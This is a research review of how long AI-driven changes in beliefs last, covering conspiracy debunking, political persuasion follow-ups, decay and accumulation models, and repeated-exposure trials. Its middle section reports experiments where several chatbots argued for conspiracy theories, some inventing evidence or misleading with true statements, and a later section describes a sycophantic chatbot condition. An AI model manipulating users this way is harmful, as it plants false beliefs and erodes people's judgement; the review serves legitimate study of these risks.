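Rabb, Levontin and colleagues ran the most useful further test of durability in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to debunk it, and others discussed remote work. Another group read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory but saw no counterarguments.

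Debunking lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the neutral conversation and by 9.3 points compared with the bare warning. The warning made the researchers' disapproval obvious, so it should have worked almost as well as debunking if participants had merely been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

After 35 to 44 days, 896 participants returned. Average belief in the debunking group was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at follow-up. By this measure, 12.0 points of the initial 14.9-point drop remained, or 80%. But belief in the control group had fallen too. People had entered the study because they endorsed a theory strongly at that moment, and some would have given a lower rating on another day anyway. This tendency of extreme scores to move back towards the average is called regression to the mean, and it narrows the gap between the groups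 even if nobody who talked to the chatbot changes back.

Rabb and colleagues therefore estimated persistence with a regression:

change from start to recontact = a + p × immediate change + b × first rating + error

A p of 1 means the immediate change survived completely, and a p of 0 means none of it did. The estimated p was 0.49, which would leave about 6 points of the 13.1-point effect. This estimate can differ from retention, which compares randomly assigned groups at both dates, because the regression counts immediate changes from any cause. A careless second rating, for example, creates a change that disappears by the next survey, which pulls p down. Anything else that affected a person's answers both after the conversation and a month later would push p up. When the groups were compared directly at recontact, belief was still lower among people who had talked to the debunking chatbot.

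The 2024 study and the antisemitism study differ less than "no fading" and "half gone" suggest. The 2024 study measured whether belief changed after the conversation ended, and by that measure 80% of the drop in the antisemitism study remained. Still, any forecast of cumulative influence has to take the control group into account.

The conversations had a less certain effect on attitudes towards Jews. Average favourability showed no clear change, though it rose by 7.3 points among people who had started out unfavourable. The regression estimated that 53% of that increase persisted, but the direct comparison between groups a month later found no significant difference.

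Debunking might also have a lasting effect by making people more sceptical of the next conspiracy theory. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations within about a week and a half of each event lowered belief in participants' own theories by about 7 points, even though few facts were known.

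Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely than the control groups to think that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden (their odds were about half as high). But one month after the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan (−0.5 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 2.4). They did not ask again about the original theory in either follow-up, so these results do not measure how much of the 7-point reduction remained.

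### When the model argues for the conspiracy

AI might also be able to increase belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory, meaning they rated it between 25 and 75. Each participant talked with a model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. There was no neutral group, so the figures below are changes from each participant's first rating.

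| Model | Arguing for the theory, in points | Arguing against it, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, participants who heard the case for a conspiracy theory moved towards it about as far as those who heard the case against it moved away. Very large changes were more common with debunking: in the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points in that direction, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Participants rated the conspiracy-promoting model's arguments as stronger and said they had learned more from it. But debunking had a much larger effect on the social media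 posts they wrote afterwards.

Unlike the models in the table, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a conspiracy theory when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. It tried to persuade people of the theory in only 21% of those conversations, compared with 88% or more for Claude, Gemini and Grok. Standard GPT-4o had complied almost as often as the version without safeguards. Developers can evidently prevent much of this behaviour, but most had not done so in the models tested.

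Requiring accuracy made the model less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for a theory, it did not really try, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. The share of clearly false claims among its supporting arguments fell from 23% to 6%.

The remaining effect shows the limits of checking claims one at a time. A model can mislead with true statements, which the researchers call paltering. For example, it can mention a real meeting, a real financial interest and a real gap in the official account, and let the reader infer a connection. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points.

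Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then received a correction. They read that the AI might have used false information, confirmed that they understood this, and had a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant thought the government might be using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after the persuasive conversation and fell to 10 after the correction.

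This reversal is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The correction followed within minutes, addressed the exact claims the person had heard, and came with an admission that the first AI had probably misled them. People who encounter false claims in ordinary life may get a correction weeks later, from a source they trust less, or not at all. The experiment did not separate the effect of the admission from that of the rebuttal.

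### Why debunking might last

Costello and colleagues attribute the durability in their 2024 study to the evidence the AI presented. A long-standing theory in psychology holds that people tend to keep a new view longer when they reached it by thinking through arguments than when superficial cues or emotion swayed them. A conspiracy theory is mostly a claim about what happened, so a specific fact can remove a reason for believing it. Someone who has learned that the steel in a building didn't have to melt for the building to collapse doesn't need to be persuaded of it again.

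If this explanation is right, the effects of conversations built on evidence should fade less than those of conversations built on stories or sympathy, and changes in factual beliefs should last longer than changes in preferences. In the *Just the Facts* experiments, belief fell by only 3.8 points when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. Warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, nor did presenting the exchange as a debate. But Costello and colleagues compared these versions immediately after the conversation, so evidence could explain why the effect is large without explaining why it lasts. Political conversations also persuade largely through facts, yet their effects tend to fade more than those of conversations about conspiracy theories.

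Participants may also have heard few arguments for their conspiracy theory in the weeks after the conversation. Someone who stops believing that the Moon landings were faked can easily go two months without hearing those arguments again, whereas a voter in an election campaign constantly hears arguments from both parties. If so, how long the effect lasts would depend on what people hear afterwards as much as on the conversation, and it should fade faster for theories that are in the news and for people whose friends share the belief.

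The available data hardly test this prediction. *Just the Facts* asked participants whether people close to them agreed with their theory, and debunking still lowered belief by 7.3 points among the quarter who reported the most agreement. But participants gave those ratings before the people close to them had any chance to reply. The 2024 article's main comparison of topics, from election fraud to COVID-19, also uses ratings from just after the conversation. To find out whether renewed exposure matters, researchers would need to compare topics or social circles when they recontact participants, or show some participants the case for the conspiracy again.

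The reduction may look more durable than it is because of selective return. People who enjoyed the conversation and changed their minds may be more willing to take another survey than those who felt lectured or went back to their old view. If so, people who returned should have changed their beliefs more during the original conversation than people who did not, and the estimate should shrink when researchers adjust for this difference.

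In the 2024 study, dropout at two months was almost equal in the two groups (32% and 31%), and treated participants who returned had started with similar beliefs to those who did not. Dropout could still have depended on how people responded to the conversation. Similar numbers can leave each group for different reasons, and of two people who start with a belief rating of 80, one may drop to 40 while the other stays at 80.

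The study of unfolding conspiracies gives a better idea of how much selection could matter, because Costello and colleagues gave more weight to returning participants who resembled those who had dropped out. This barely changed the results of the Trump follow-up. In the Kirk experiment, participants' likelihood of returning was related to the conversation they were assigned and their belief afterward. There, the weighting lowered the estimated reduction in general conspiracy beliefs from 3.3 to 2.3 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Selection can clearly account for a small lasting effect, but it is much less likely to account for all of the 2024 result. That effect would still be about 11 points even if everyone missing at two months had reverted to their original belief.

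### From debunking to manipulation

Durable debunking does not by itself show that manipulation would last. People who give up a false theory after talking to a chatbot will mostly find the same evidence again if they search for the theory, ask a doctor or open an encyclopaedia. If a chatbot instead persuades them of a false theory, those sources will mostly contradict it. Two effects of equal size on the first day could therefore be very different a month later.

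How long manipulation would last depends on why changed beliefs last. If they last because people accept specific evidence, the effects of invented evidence could last too, since participants in the pro-conspiracy experiments found it convincing at the time. If they last because nobody reopens the subject, manipulation would be most durable on obscure matters, such as an accusation against a local official that no newspaper investigates. On a widely covered subject, people would soon see a correction. Selective return to follow-up surveys could make either effect look more lasting than it is.

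The participants also differed. The debunking studies recruited believers, who started at around 80 on the scale, while the pro-conspiracy experiments recruited undecided people, who started at about 55. Undecided people may be easier to move in either direction, and easier to move back. Much manipulation also doesn't involve a factual theory. A chatbot could exploit someone's loneliness to keep them subscribed, or their fear to sell them insurance, and a study of beliefs about the Moon landings provides little evidence about how long such influence would last.

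Researchers have not followed the pro-conspiracy effect over time, for a good ethical reason. Costello and colleagues corrected every participant assigned to a conspiracy-promoting model before that person left the study, so a later survey could not have measured the uncorrected effect.

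## How quickly shifts in political and moral attitudes fade

Shifts in political attitudes fade faster than drops in conspiracy beliefs. In the largest studies, between a quarter and two fifths of the immediate effect remained after about a month, and about a seventh, or about 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100, remained after a median of ten months.

### After one month

In the first of the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people a month after they had talked to GPT-4o about British policy. The first conversation, on one of ten issues, had shifted attitudes by about 9 points, and about 3.3 points (36%) remained. The second was on an issue from a much larger pool, and 42% of its effect remained. Since the two results are similar, the choice of those ten issues probably doesn't explain the persistence.

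The estimate for the American presidential election is less reliable. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, reports that roughly a third of the effect persisted a month later. This figure comes from a regression by Lin and colleagues which, like the one described above for antisemitic conspiracy theories, predicts each participant's change at recontact from their immediate change. The coefficient was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.44).

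They chose the regression because a direct comparison between the groups can easily miss a small lasting effect. In 400 simulated scenarios, the direct comparison detected a lasting effect in 41% and the regression in 85%. But the simulations leave out careless answers and other immediate changes that persuasion didn't cause. When Lin and colleagues compared the randomly assigned groups directly, 26% of the effect remained, or about 0.8 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

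Estimates of such small remaining effects are noisy, as the results on voting intentions show. The effect on the share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points immediately and 3.0 points at recontact, while the effect on the share choosing Trump fell from 2.2 points to 0.04. But each estimate at recontact has an uncertainty of about 2.5 points either way, so the two effects could easily have faded by the same amount.

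At the end of the first session, the researchers also told these participants something a real campaign wouldn't tell its audience, that the model had been trying to persuade them and that they shouldn't treat its messages as impartial advice. If this warning led some people to discount what they had heard, persuasion without it would last longer.

### After ten months

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone who had talked to a human or AI persuader, along with the control group, to take another survey. In the three studies of attitudes, 2,782 people, about 69% of the original participants, rated the same policies again. The median delay was ten months for the two studies with debaters and five months for the study with canvassers.

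Among the conversations with follow-up data, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger (0.5 to 2.4).

Retention was 14% for the AI and 5% for the humans, but these estimates are too uncertain to show that AI persuasion fades more slowly. Dividing the ends of each interval by the immediate effect gives a range of about 3% to 26% for the AI, and an upper end of 26% for the humans as well. The AI's remaining lead may just reflect its larger initial effect.

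Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, though their intervals were wide enough that they could have missed a moderate difference. They had reason to expect faster fading, because the AI's long, rapid messages may leave people less time to examine each claim and think of objections, and attitudes that people adopt with less thought tend to fade sooner.

The effect on donations did not detectably carry over to a new decision. About four and a half months after the fundraising study, participants received another £1 bonus and chose how much of it to give to Save the Children. The AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so up to about a third of the original lead could have persisted undetected.

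### Shorter and smaller studies

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale on American support for Ukraine. All 811 participants started away from the middle. Compared with a control group, a six-minute conversation moved them 0.39 of a step closer to it, or about 6.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The control group also discussed Ukraine with a chatbot, but that chatbot was instructed to reinforce their existing views. This could have inflated the difference, though only 7% of the control group moved further from the middle.

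Walter disguised the follow-up, an average of 29 days later, as an unrelated survey with a different researcher's name, a new layout and extra questions. About 70% of participants responded, and the effect was still statistically significant. People who don't recognise a survey as a follow-up have little reason to repeat an answer to please the researcher, so this is good evidence that some real change lasted about a month.

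People can become more or less confident in a view without changing it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 participants in which GPT-4 tried to make people either more or less sure of their views on subjects such as housing and immigration. It made them less sure for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more sure. The study is evidence that doubt can last, but it doesn't show whether a new opinion would.

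*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, followed people for 18 weeks after GPT-3.5 had argued for legal kidney markets or free trade. The chatbot used one of four styles: arguments from consequences, arguments from duty, emotional appeals or stories. All four worked at first. After seven weeks, only stories still had a detectable effect, but after 18 weeks there was still a detectable effect across all four styles combined. Each group was probably too small on its own to reveal weak effects that became detectable when the researcher combined the groups. The thesis is therefore some evidence that attitude changes can last four months, but little evidence that the effects of stories last longest.

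Participants who vividly remembered the conversation had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. This does not fit well with the explanation that people keep a new view because they remember the evidence for it. People may keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons.

The experiment on moral judgement is too small to be strong evidence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 mostly young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various actions were on a nine-point scale, and 47 returned after 14 to 16 days. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately afterwards and to 6.81 at follow-up. Ratings of scenarios that participants had discussed only neutrally also fell by 0.17 between the second and third surveys, the same as the further fall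 for the others, although the abstract describes the effect as growing stronger.

The chatbot also always argued towards the middle of the scale, for leniency when someone's rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle even without persuasion. The neutral scenarios averaged about 5.5, so they are a poor guide to how far ratings that started near 7.5 would have moved on their own. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but a larger sample with matched scenarios would be a better test.

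Substantial fading can also go undetected. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a 400-person experiment in which a conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect relative to the control group was 0.187 scale points, both immediately and after 14 days. But the confidence interval for the loss extended to 0.091 points, so the data are compatible with losing nearly half the effect in two weeks.

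The table sets these results side by side. "From" marks the size of the original sample where only some participants returned.

| Study | Sample | Delay | Immediate effect | Remaining effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | From 400 | 14 days | 0.19 scale points | 0.19 scale points | About 100% |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, leniency | 47 | 14–16 days | 0.47 on a nine-point scale, net of neutral scenarios | 0.47 | About 100% |
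| *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* | From 1,968 | Up to 21 days | Lower confidence | Still lower | – |
| Walter | About 570 US adults | 29 days | 0.39 on a seven-point scale | Still detectable | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Levers* | From 29,560 UK adults | 1 month | About 9 points (first conversation) | About 3.3 points | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | 1,936 US adults | Over 1 month | About 3 points | About 0.8 points, not significant | 26% directly, 34% by regression |
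| *Durable attitude change using active processing* | People who discussed kidney markets or free trade | 18 weeks | Detectable for all styles | Detectable for all styles combined | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | 2,782 UK adults, with the row below | Median 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders | As above | Median 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not significant | 5% |
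| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead in donations | From 2,547 UK adults | 4.5 months | 14.7 pence | 1.4 pence, not significant | – |

### The rate of fading

The simplest forecast would assume that an effect loses the same proportion every month. If r is the share that survives each month, then after t months:

remaining share = r^t

If r, the share of an effect that remains after each month, were 40%, close to the *Levers* result, only 0.4^10, or about 0.01%, would be left after ten months. An effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.001 points. The effect measured at follow-up was 1.9 points, or about 14% of the original. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap, since even the bottom of the confidence interval corresponds to about 3%. Variation in the follow-up delays doesn't explain it either, because keeping 40% a month would leave only 1% after five months.

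A constant rate of decay calculated from the ten-month result doesn't fit the one-month surveys either. For 14% of the effect to remain after ten months, 82% would have to remain after the first month, which is about twice what those surveys found.

An effect with a fast-fading part and a lasting residue fits both results. If L is the share that lasts and f is the monthly survival of everything else, then:

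remaining share = L + (1 − L) × f^t

If 14% of the initial shift lasts (L) and 30% of the rest survives each month (f), then 40% of the shift remains after one month, 22% after two, 16% after three and 14% after ten. An initial shift of 12.9 points would fall to 5.2 points after one month and 2.1 after three, then barely change. A survey at six months would find almost the same effect as one at ten, but anyone forecasting from the first month alone would wrongly predict that nothing would be left.

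But the remaining shift may not be permanent. Fading could instead keep slowing without ever stopping, following the curve (1 + t)^−1.32, with t in months. This curve also leaves 40% of the initial shift after one month. After ten months it leaves about 4%, which is low but still within the range the follow-up allows. The two patterns can't be distinguished with existing surveys, but after two years the first would leave 14% and the second about 1.4%.

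The experiments behind these figures also differ in more than the delay. The one-month result comes from GPT-4o using a range of persuasion strategies. The ten-month result comes from mostly newer models, all of which argued from facts and evidence, on issues that elite debaters had picked as the easiest to argue. Perhaps 60% of the effect in the ten-month experiment remained after one month, but nobody surveyed its participants then. The apparent slowdown in fading could therefore be partly due to differences between the studies.

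### Missing participants and outside events

Estimates of how much of a shift lasts can be too high or too low when dropout depends on the treatment or on how people responded to it, a problem called differential attrition. Suppose that, months after talking to an AI, half of a group still holds a 4-point shift and the other half has gone back to its original view. The true remaining effect is 2 points. If everyone who kept the shift takes the follow-up survey but only half of the others do, the average shift among respondents is about 2.7 points.

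Researchers can check for some forms of dropout bias. Walter compared the immediate effect among people who later returned with the effect in the full sample and found almost no difference. Lin and colleagues found that the candidate the AI had supported did not predict who came back. They also reran the regression assuming the effect had disappeared completely in the 16% who did not return, which lowered the coefficient from 0.34 to 0.25. None of these checks can show whether someone reverted to their old view during the following month and then declined the survey, though the rerun regression allows for that possibility.

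In the ten-month follow-up, return rates were similar for people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave extra weight to some participants to compensate for dropout, and calculated bounds on how much uneven dropout could affect the results. A common way to calculate such bounds is to trim the group with the higher return rate. If 70% of one group and 65% of the other return, the researcher removes the surplus from the first group, once by dropping the people with the highest ratings and once by dropping those with the lowest. The effect lies between the two results, provided that the treatment didn't make some people more likely to return and others less likely.

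The AI's lead over humans remained after these checks. The AI's 1.9-point effect against the control group needs the same checks, because the lower end of its interval is only 0.4 points. If the effect had disappeared in the 31% of participants who didn't return, the average across the original sample would be about 0.69 × 1.9, or 1.3 points.

Outside events are less of a threat to the comparison between groups, because both groups live through them. Walter's follow-up took place in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office, but both groups saw the same news. Events can still change how long an effect appears to last. If a crisis pushes nearly everyone towards the same end of the scale, the groups will converge even though nobody has forgotten the conversation. If the news confirms something the AI said, the effect may last longer than it would in a quiet month. Retention therefore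 depends partly on when researchers measure it, and they may find different results during a campaign than in the year after an election.

Another weakness of the ten-month follow-up is that Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister it, meaning they did not publish a plan for it in advance. Without such a plan, researchers can choose the date or analysis that gives the most interesting result. Hackenburg's team limited that freedom by reusing the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments and changing only the outcome. Researchers searching for durable persuasion would also be unlikely to choose an analysis showing that most of the effect disappeared. The claim that a small effect survived is less secure, because a modest change in the analysis could make that effect statistically insignificant.

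Lin and colleagues preregistered their regression but later added the adjustment for participants' first ratings. They write in their supplement that the results are virtually the same without it, but they list the unadjusted coefficient for candidate preference as 0.72. That number and its interval are identical to those from another analysis in different units, so 0.72 is probably a copying error and not evidence that 72% of the effect persisted.

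### Lasting change in a few people

The 2 points left after ten months are an average, so they could be concentrated in a few people. If one person in twenty had kept a shift of 38 points while everyone else returned to their original view, those few would have changed their minds and might vote differently or argue for their new position.

The immediate effects were often uneven in this way. In Walter's experiment, 62% of the people who talked to the depolarising chatbot did not change their answer. About 33% moved towards the middle, compared with 9% of the control group. The average shift of 0.39 steps therefore came mostly from an extra quarter of participants who moved by about a step and a half each. In the studies with debaters, 48% of participants who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, but the average at ten months does not show how many of them still did.

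The average shift would also fade quickly and then level off if some people changed their minds permanently and everyone else reverted within a few months. If the people who never changed back accounted for 14% of the total initial shift, the average would level off at 14% of its initial size, even though no individual's attitude followed that curve.

A large change in one person's rating doesn't show that the AI persuaded them, since some people in the control group change their answers too. Researchers would have to compare the share of people in each group whose ratings had changed a lot by the follow-up. If the AI had permanently shifted one in twenty people by 38 points, and no one else, the share with large changes would be about 5 percentage points higher in the AI group than in the control group, even though the averages would differ by only 1.9 points.

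## Whether repeated conversations add up

If only about 2 points of a 13-point shift remain ten months after a conversation, a population's views depend heavily on whether further conversations only maintain the effect or build on it. Few experiments have tried to persuade the same people about the same subject more than once, so the first step is to work out what the single-conversation results would imply.

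### A model of repeated exposure

Suppose someone has a monthly conversation about one issue, always with a chatbot that argues for the same side. Each conversation adds e points to their rating, and a share r of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. If S_n is the accumulated shift just after conversation number n, then:

S_n = e + r × S_(n−1)

Take e = 10 and r = 0.4, which is close to the one-month retention of political attitude shifts. The first conversation moves the person by 10 points. Four of these are left a month later, so the second conversation brings the total to 14, the third to 15.6 and the fourth to 16.2. The gains shrink because a larger shift loses more points each month. Growth stops when the monthly loss, (1 − r) × S, equals the monthly gain, e:

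ceiling = e ÷ (1 − r) = 10 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 16.7 points

That is the shift immediately after a conversation. It drops to 6.7 points by the day before the next one, and if the conversations stop, about 1 point is left after three months. Under these assumptions, anyone who wanted to maintain the shift would have to keep talking to people indefinitely.

More frequent conversations raise the ceiling because less of the shift fades between them. At the same rate of fading, about 80% of a shift survives one week, so weekly conversations would have a ceiling of 49 points. For daily conversations, the formula gives a ceiling of more than 300 points on a 100-point scale. So e cannot stay at 10 when conversations are close together, and the model is more believable for conversations some weeks apart.

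Now suppose that 14% of each effect is permanent, the share that Hackenburg and colleagues found after ten months. Then p = 1.4 of the 10 points never fade and f = 30% of the rest survives each month, which still leaves 4 points one month after a single conversation. But the total after n conversations is now:

S_n = p × n + (e − p) × (1 − f^n) ÷ (1 − f)

The second term levels off at 12.3 points. The first grows by 1.4 points a month for as long as the conversations continue.

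If the effect of each conversation instead keeps fading, ever more slowly but without stopping, along the earlier curve (1 + t)^−1.32, the total shift levels off at about 37 points. Getting there would take a long time, since five years of monthly conversations would produce a shift of only 29 points.

| Monthly conversations | Constant fading, in points | 14% of each effect permanent, in points | Fading that keeps slowing, in points |
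|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| 6 | 16.6 | 20.7 | 20.1 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 29.1 | 23.3 |
| 24 | 16.7 | 45.9 | 26.0 |
| 60 | 16.7 | 96.3 | 28.8 |

The columns differ by less than a point after three conversations, too little for an ordinary survey experiment to detect, but by up to 80 points after five years. If the conversations stopped after the first year, almost none of the effect would remain six months later if it faded at a constant rate, but about 17 points would remain if part of each conversation's effect were permanent. Researchers who recontact people a month after one conversation therefore learn almost nothing about which outcome to expect.

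The 96-point figure is not a forecast, because the formula has no ceiling. Someone who starts at 50 has only 50 points left to move, and most people have commitments that no amount of argument would shift. The permanent part is also uncertain. If about 3% to 26% of the effect remains at ten months, each conversation would leave a residue of 0.3 to 2.6 points.

### Abelson's argument and its critics

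Psychologists were arguing about accumulation long before chatbots. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much skill matters in a single at bat, one batter's turn at hitting in baseball. Abelson measured this as a share of variance, meaning how much of the variation in outcomes (hit or no hit) comes from differences in ability between batters. Major league players get a hit in about 27% of at bats, and their true averages have a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. So:

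share due to skill = 0.025² ÷ (0.27 × 0.73) ≈ 0.003

Batting skill explains about a third of 1% of the variation in the outcome of a single at bat. When Abelson asked faculty and graduate students in Yale's psychology department, all trained in statistics, to estimate this share, the median of their 61 guesses was 25%. Even between a very good batter, who averages .320, and a poor one, who averages .220, skill explains only 1.3% of the variation.

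Baseball fans are still right that skill matters, because a regular player bats hundreds of times a season. Over 500 at bats, most of the luck averages out, and Abelson's figures imply that skill then explains about 60% of the differences between players' batting averages. Abelson concluded that a tiny effect deserves attention if it is reliably above zero and accumulates in practice. He named the persuasive effects of advertising as a possible example.

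Abelson's argument fits some kinds of AI influence better than others. A slight slant in a chatbot's everyday answers, too weak to detect in any one answer but present in thousands, is much closer to his case than a one-sided conversation that moves people by 10 points, which is not a tiny effect. The baseball analogy also assumes perfect retention (r = 1 in the model above), since a hit in April still counts in September. Attitudes behave more as if over half of each change were erased every month. The argument applies more directly to signatures and donations, which do not fade.

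A 2026 reply to Abelson, *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, uses a statistical illustration to argue that the baseball example is unrealistically favourable to accumulation. Small departures from its assumptions can greatly change the long-run effect, even if people never get used to the stimulus, and can make it smaller than the effect on a single occasion. For instance, the effect of batting skill accumulates because a good batter is good all season. If which of two batters was better changed at random from day to day, their differences would mostly cancel out over the season. Similarly, a chatbot whose slant changed with the wording of each question would push a user in opposite directions on different days.

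Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, object less to the arithmetic of accumulation than to how researchers use it. They examined the 48 citations of an influential article arguing that small effects matter. Thirty-one used it to justify a result's importance, and none of the citing articles considered why the result might not matter. Anvari and colleagues want anyone who relies on accumulation to name the mechanisms that would counteract it and explain why those mechanisms would not outweigh it. They ask the same of people who dismiss an effect as too small.

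Several of the opposing mechanisms that Anvari and colleagues list fit the model. Habituation, or getting used to a stimulus, makes e smaller each time. So does reactance, the tendency to push back when one feels pressured. Some psychological states return to a set point, as people's happiness often does after good or bad news. If an attitude had a set point, any change in it would fade completely unless one push were large enough to establish a new set point, so many small pushes would achieve less than a single big one. Anvari and colleagues also cite a 1969 street experiment in which passers-by copied a group of people staring up at an empty sky. Adding people to the group beyond the fifth had little effect.

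### Opinions over several sessions

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of repeated conversations about public issues, followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly sessions in spring 2025, for a total of 3,080 conversations. Each participant discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics with one of four models, keeping the same topic and model throughout. They began each session by writing at least 50 words, then exchanged ten messages with the model. Afterwards they rated, on a scale of up to 100, how strongly they still held their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

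In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report that participants' convictions changed little. People who were highly convinced after the first session rarely became less so, and hardly anyone moved from one end of the scale to the other in a single step. Participants' ratings of how much their opinions had changed varied more, and many were fairly high. The two results are compatible, since someone can learn from a conversation and feel influenced by it but keep the same position.

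If each session had added 10 points and 80% of the shift had survived each week, the total would have risen from 10 points after the first session to 29 after the fourth. Talk2AI found no such rise, but it was not designed to produce one, since the models had no assigned position to defend. A hidden instruction told them to point out fallacies in the participant's first message, and later ones told them to keep replies to about 100 words and not let the participant change the subject. The chat page also offered participants ready-made ways to challenge the model, such as asking whether it was sure. The result is evidence that weekly debate with a critical chatbot leaves convictions mostly intact, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of weekly exposure to a chatbot that argues for one side.

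The measurements also have gaps. Participants rated their conviction only after each conversation, so the first rating already includes any effect of the first conversation. There was no control group. To show that convictions were stable, the researchers compared each person's sequence of ratings with randomly shuffled ones. People would pass this test as long as their ratings resembled their own earlier ones, even if the whole group were drifting by a few points.

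Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of how much opinion change people reported. The paper's title overstates this as a claim that AI can persuade only susceptible people. People who trust chatbots may be more likely to credit them with changing their minds. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered ended up in the data, and those who trusted chatbots may also have been more willing to stay in the study.

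In the climate experiment *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) assigned 576 Americans to talk with one of four animated speaking characters, type to an ordinary chatbot, or have no conversation (the control group). The characters were a beluga whale, likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. After one conversation of at least five minutes, people who had talked to any of the four characters chose more sustainable products in a simulated shop than the control group did, but only the whale improved attitudes to the environment.

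Participants were offered a second session some weeks later, and 287 people returned for a final session about two months after the first. Before any further conversation, the whale group still chose more sustainable products than the control group, but no group's attitudes were detectably different, so attitudes showed no visible build-up. A software fault left usable records of the middle session for only 142 people, with 13 to 21 in each group that had talked to an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether that session added anything. Kalla's eight-week experiment with covert persuasion found little effect on political views, which is also evidence against rapid accumulation.

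Some indirect evidence comes from the length of single conversations. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues replaced the debunking dialogue with one tailored message for some participants, and in another version roughly halved the length of the AI's replies. Neither change substantially weakened the effect. In political experiments, a message that takes a minute to read had about two thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation. The first few arguments seem to produce most of the effect. If a second conversation mostly continues the first, it should add well under 10 points, though it could still restore any of the original effect that had faded.

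### Reliance on AI

Two other trials had many more sessions, but they measured how much people rely on AI and collected little data on participants' opinions about public questions. Reliance could make later persuasion easier.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, recruited 1,400 American adults for a three-week study. One group had no AI conversations. Participants in the other groups asked GPT-4o for advice about personal matters in 12 sessions of at least seven turns each. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Depending on the group, the model affirmed whatever the user thought (sycophancy), stayed neutral or challenged the user's reasoning.

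Participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to the AI and to people close to them. On a seven-point scale, the preference for people was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, a standardised effect of 0.19. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-life social contacts, averaging 5.51 out of seven compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

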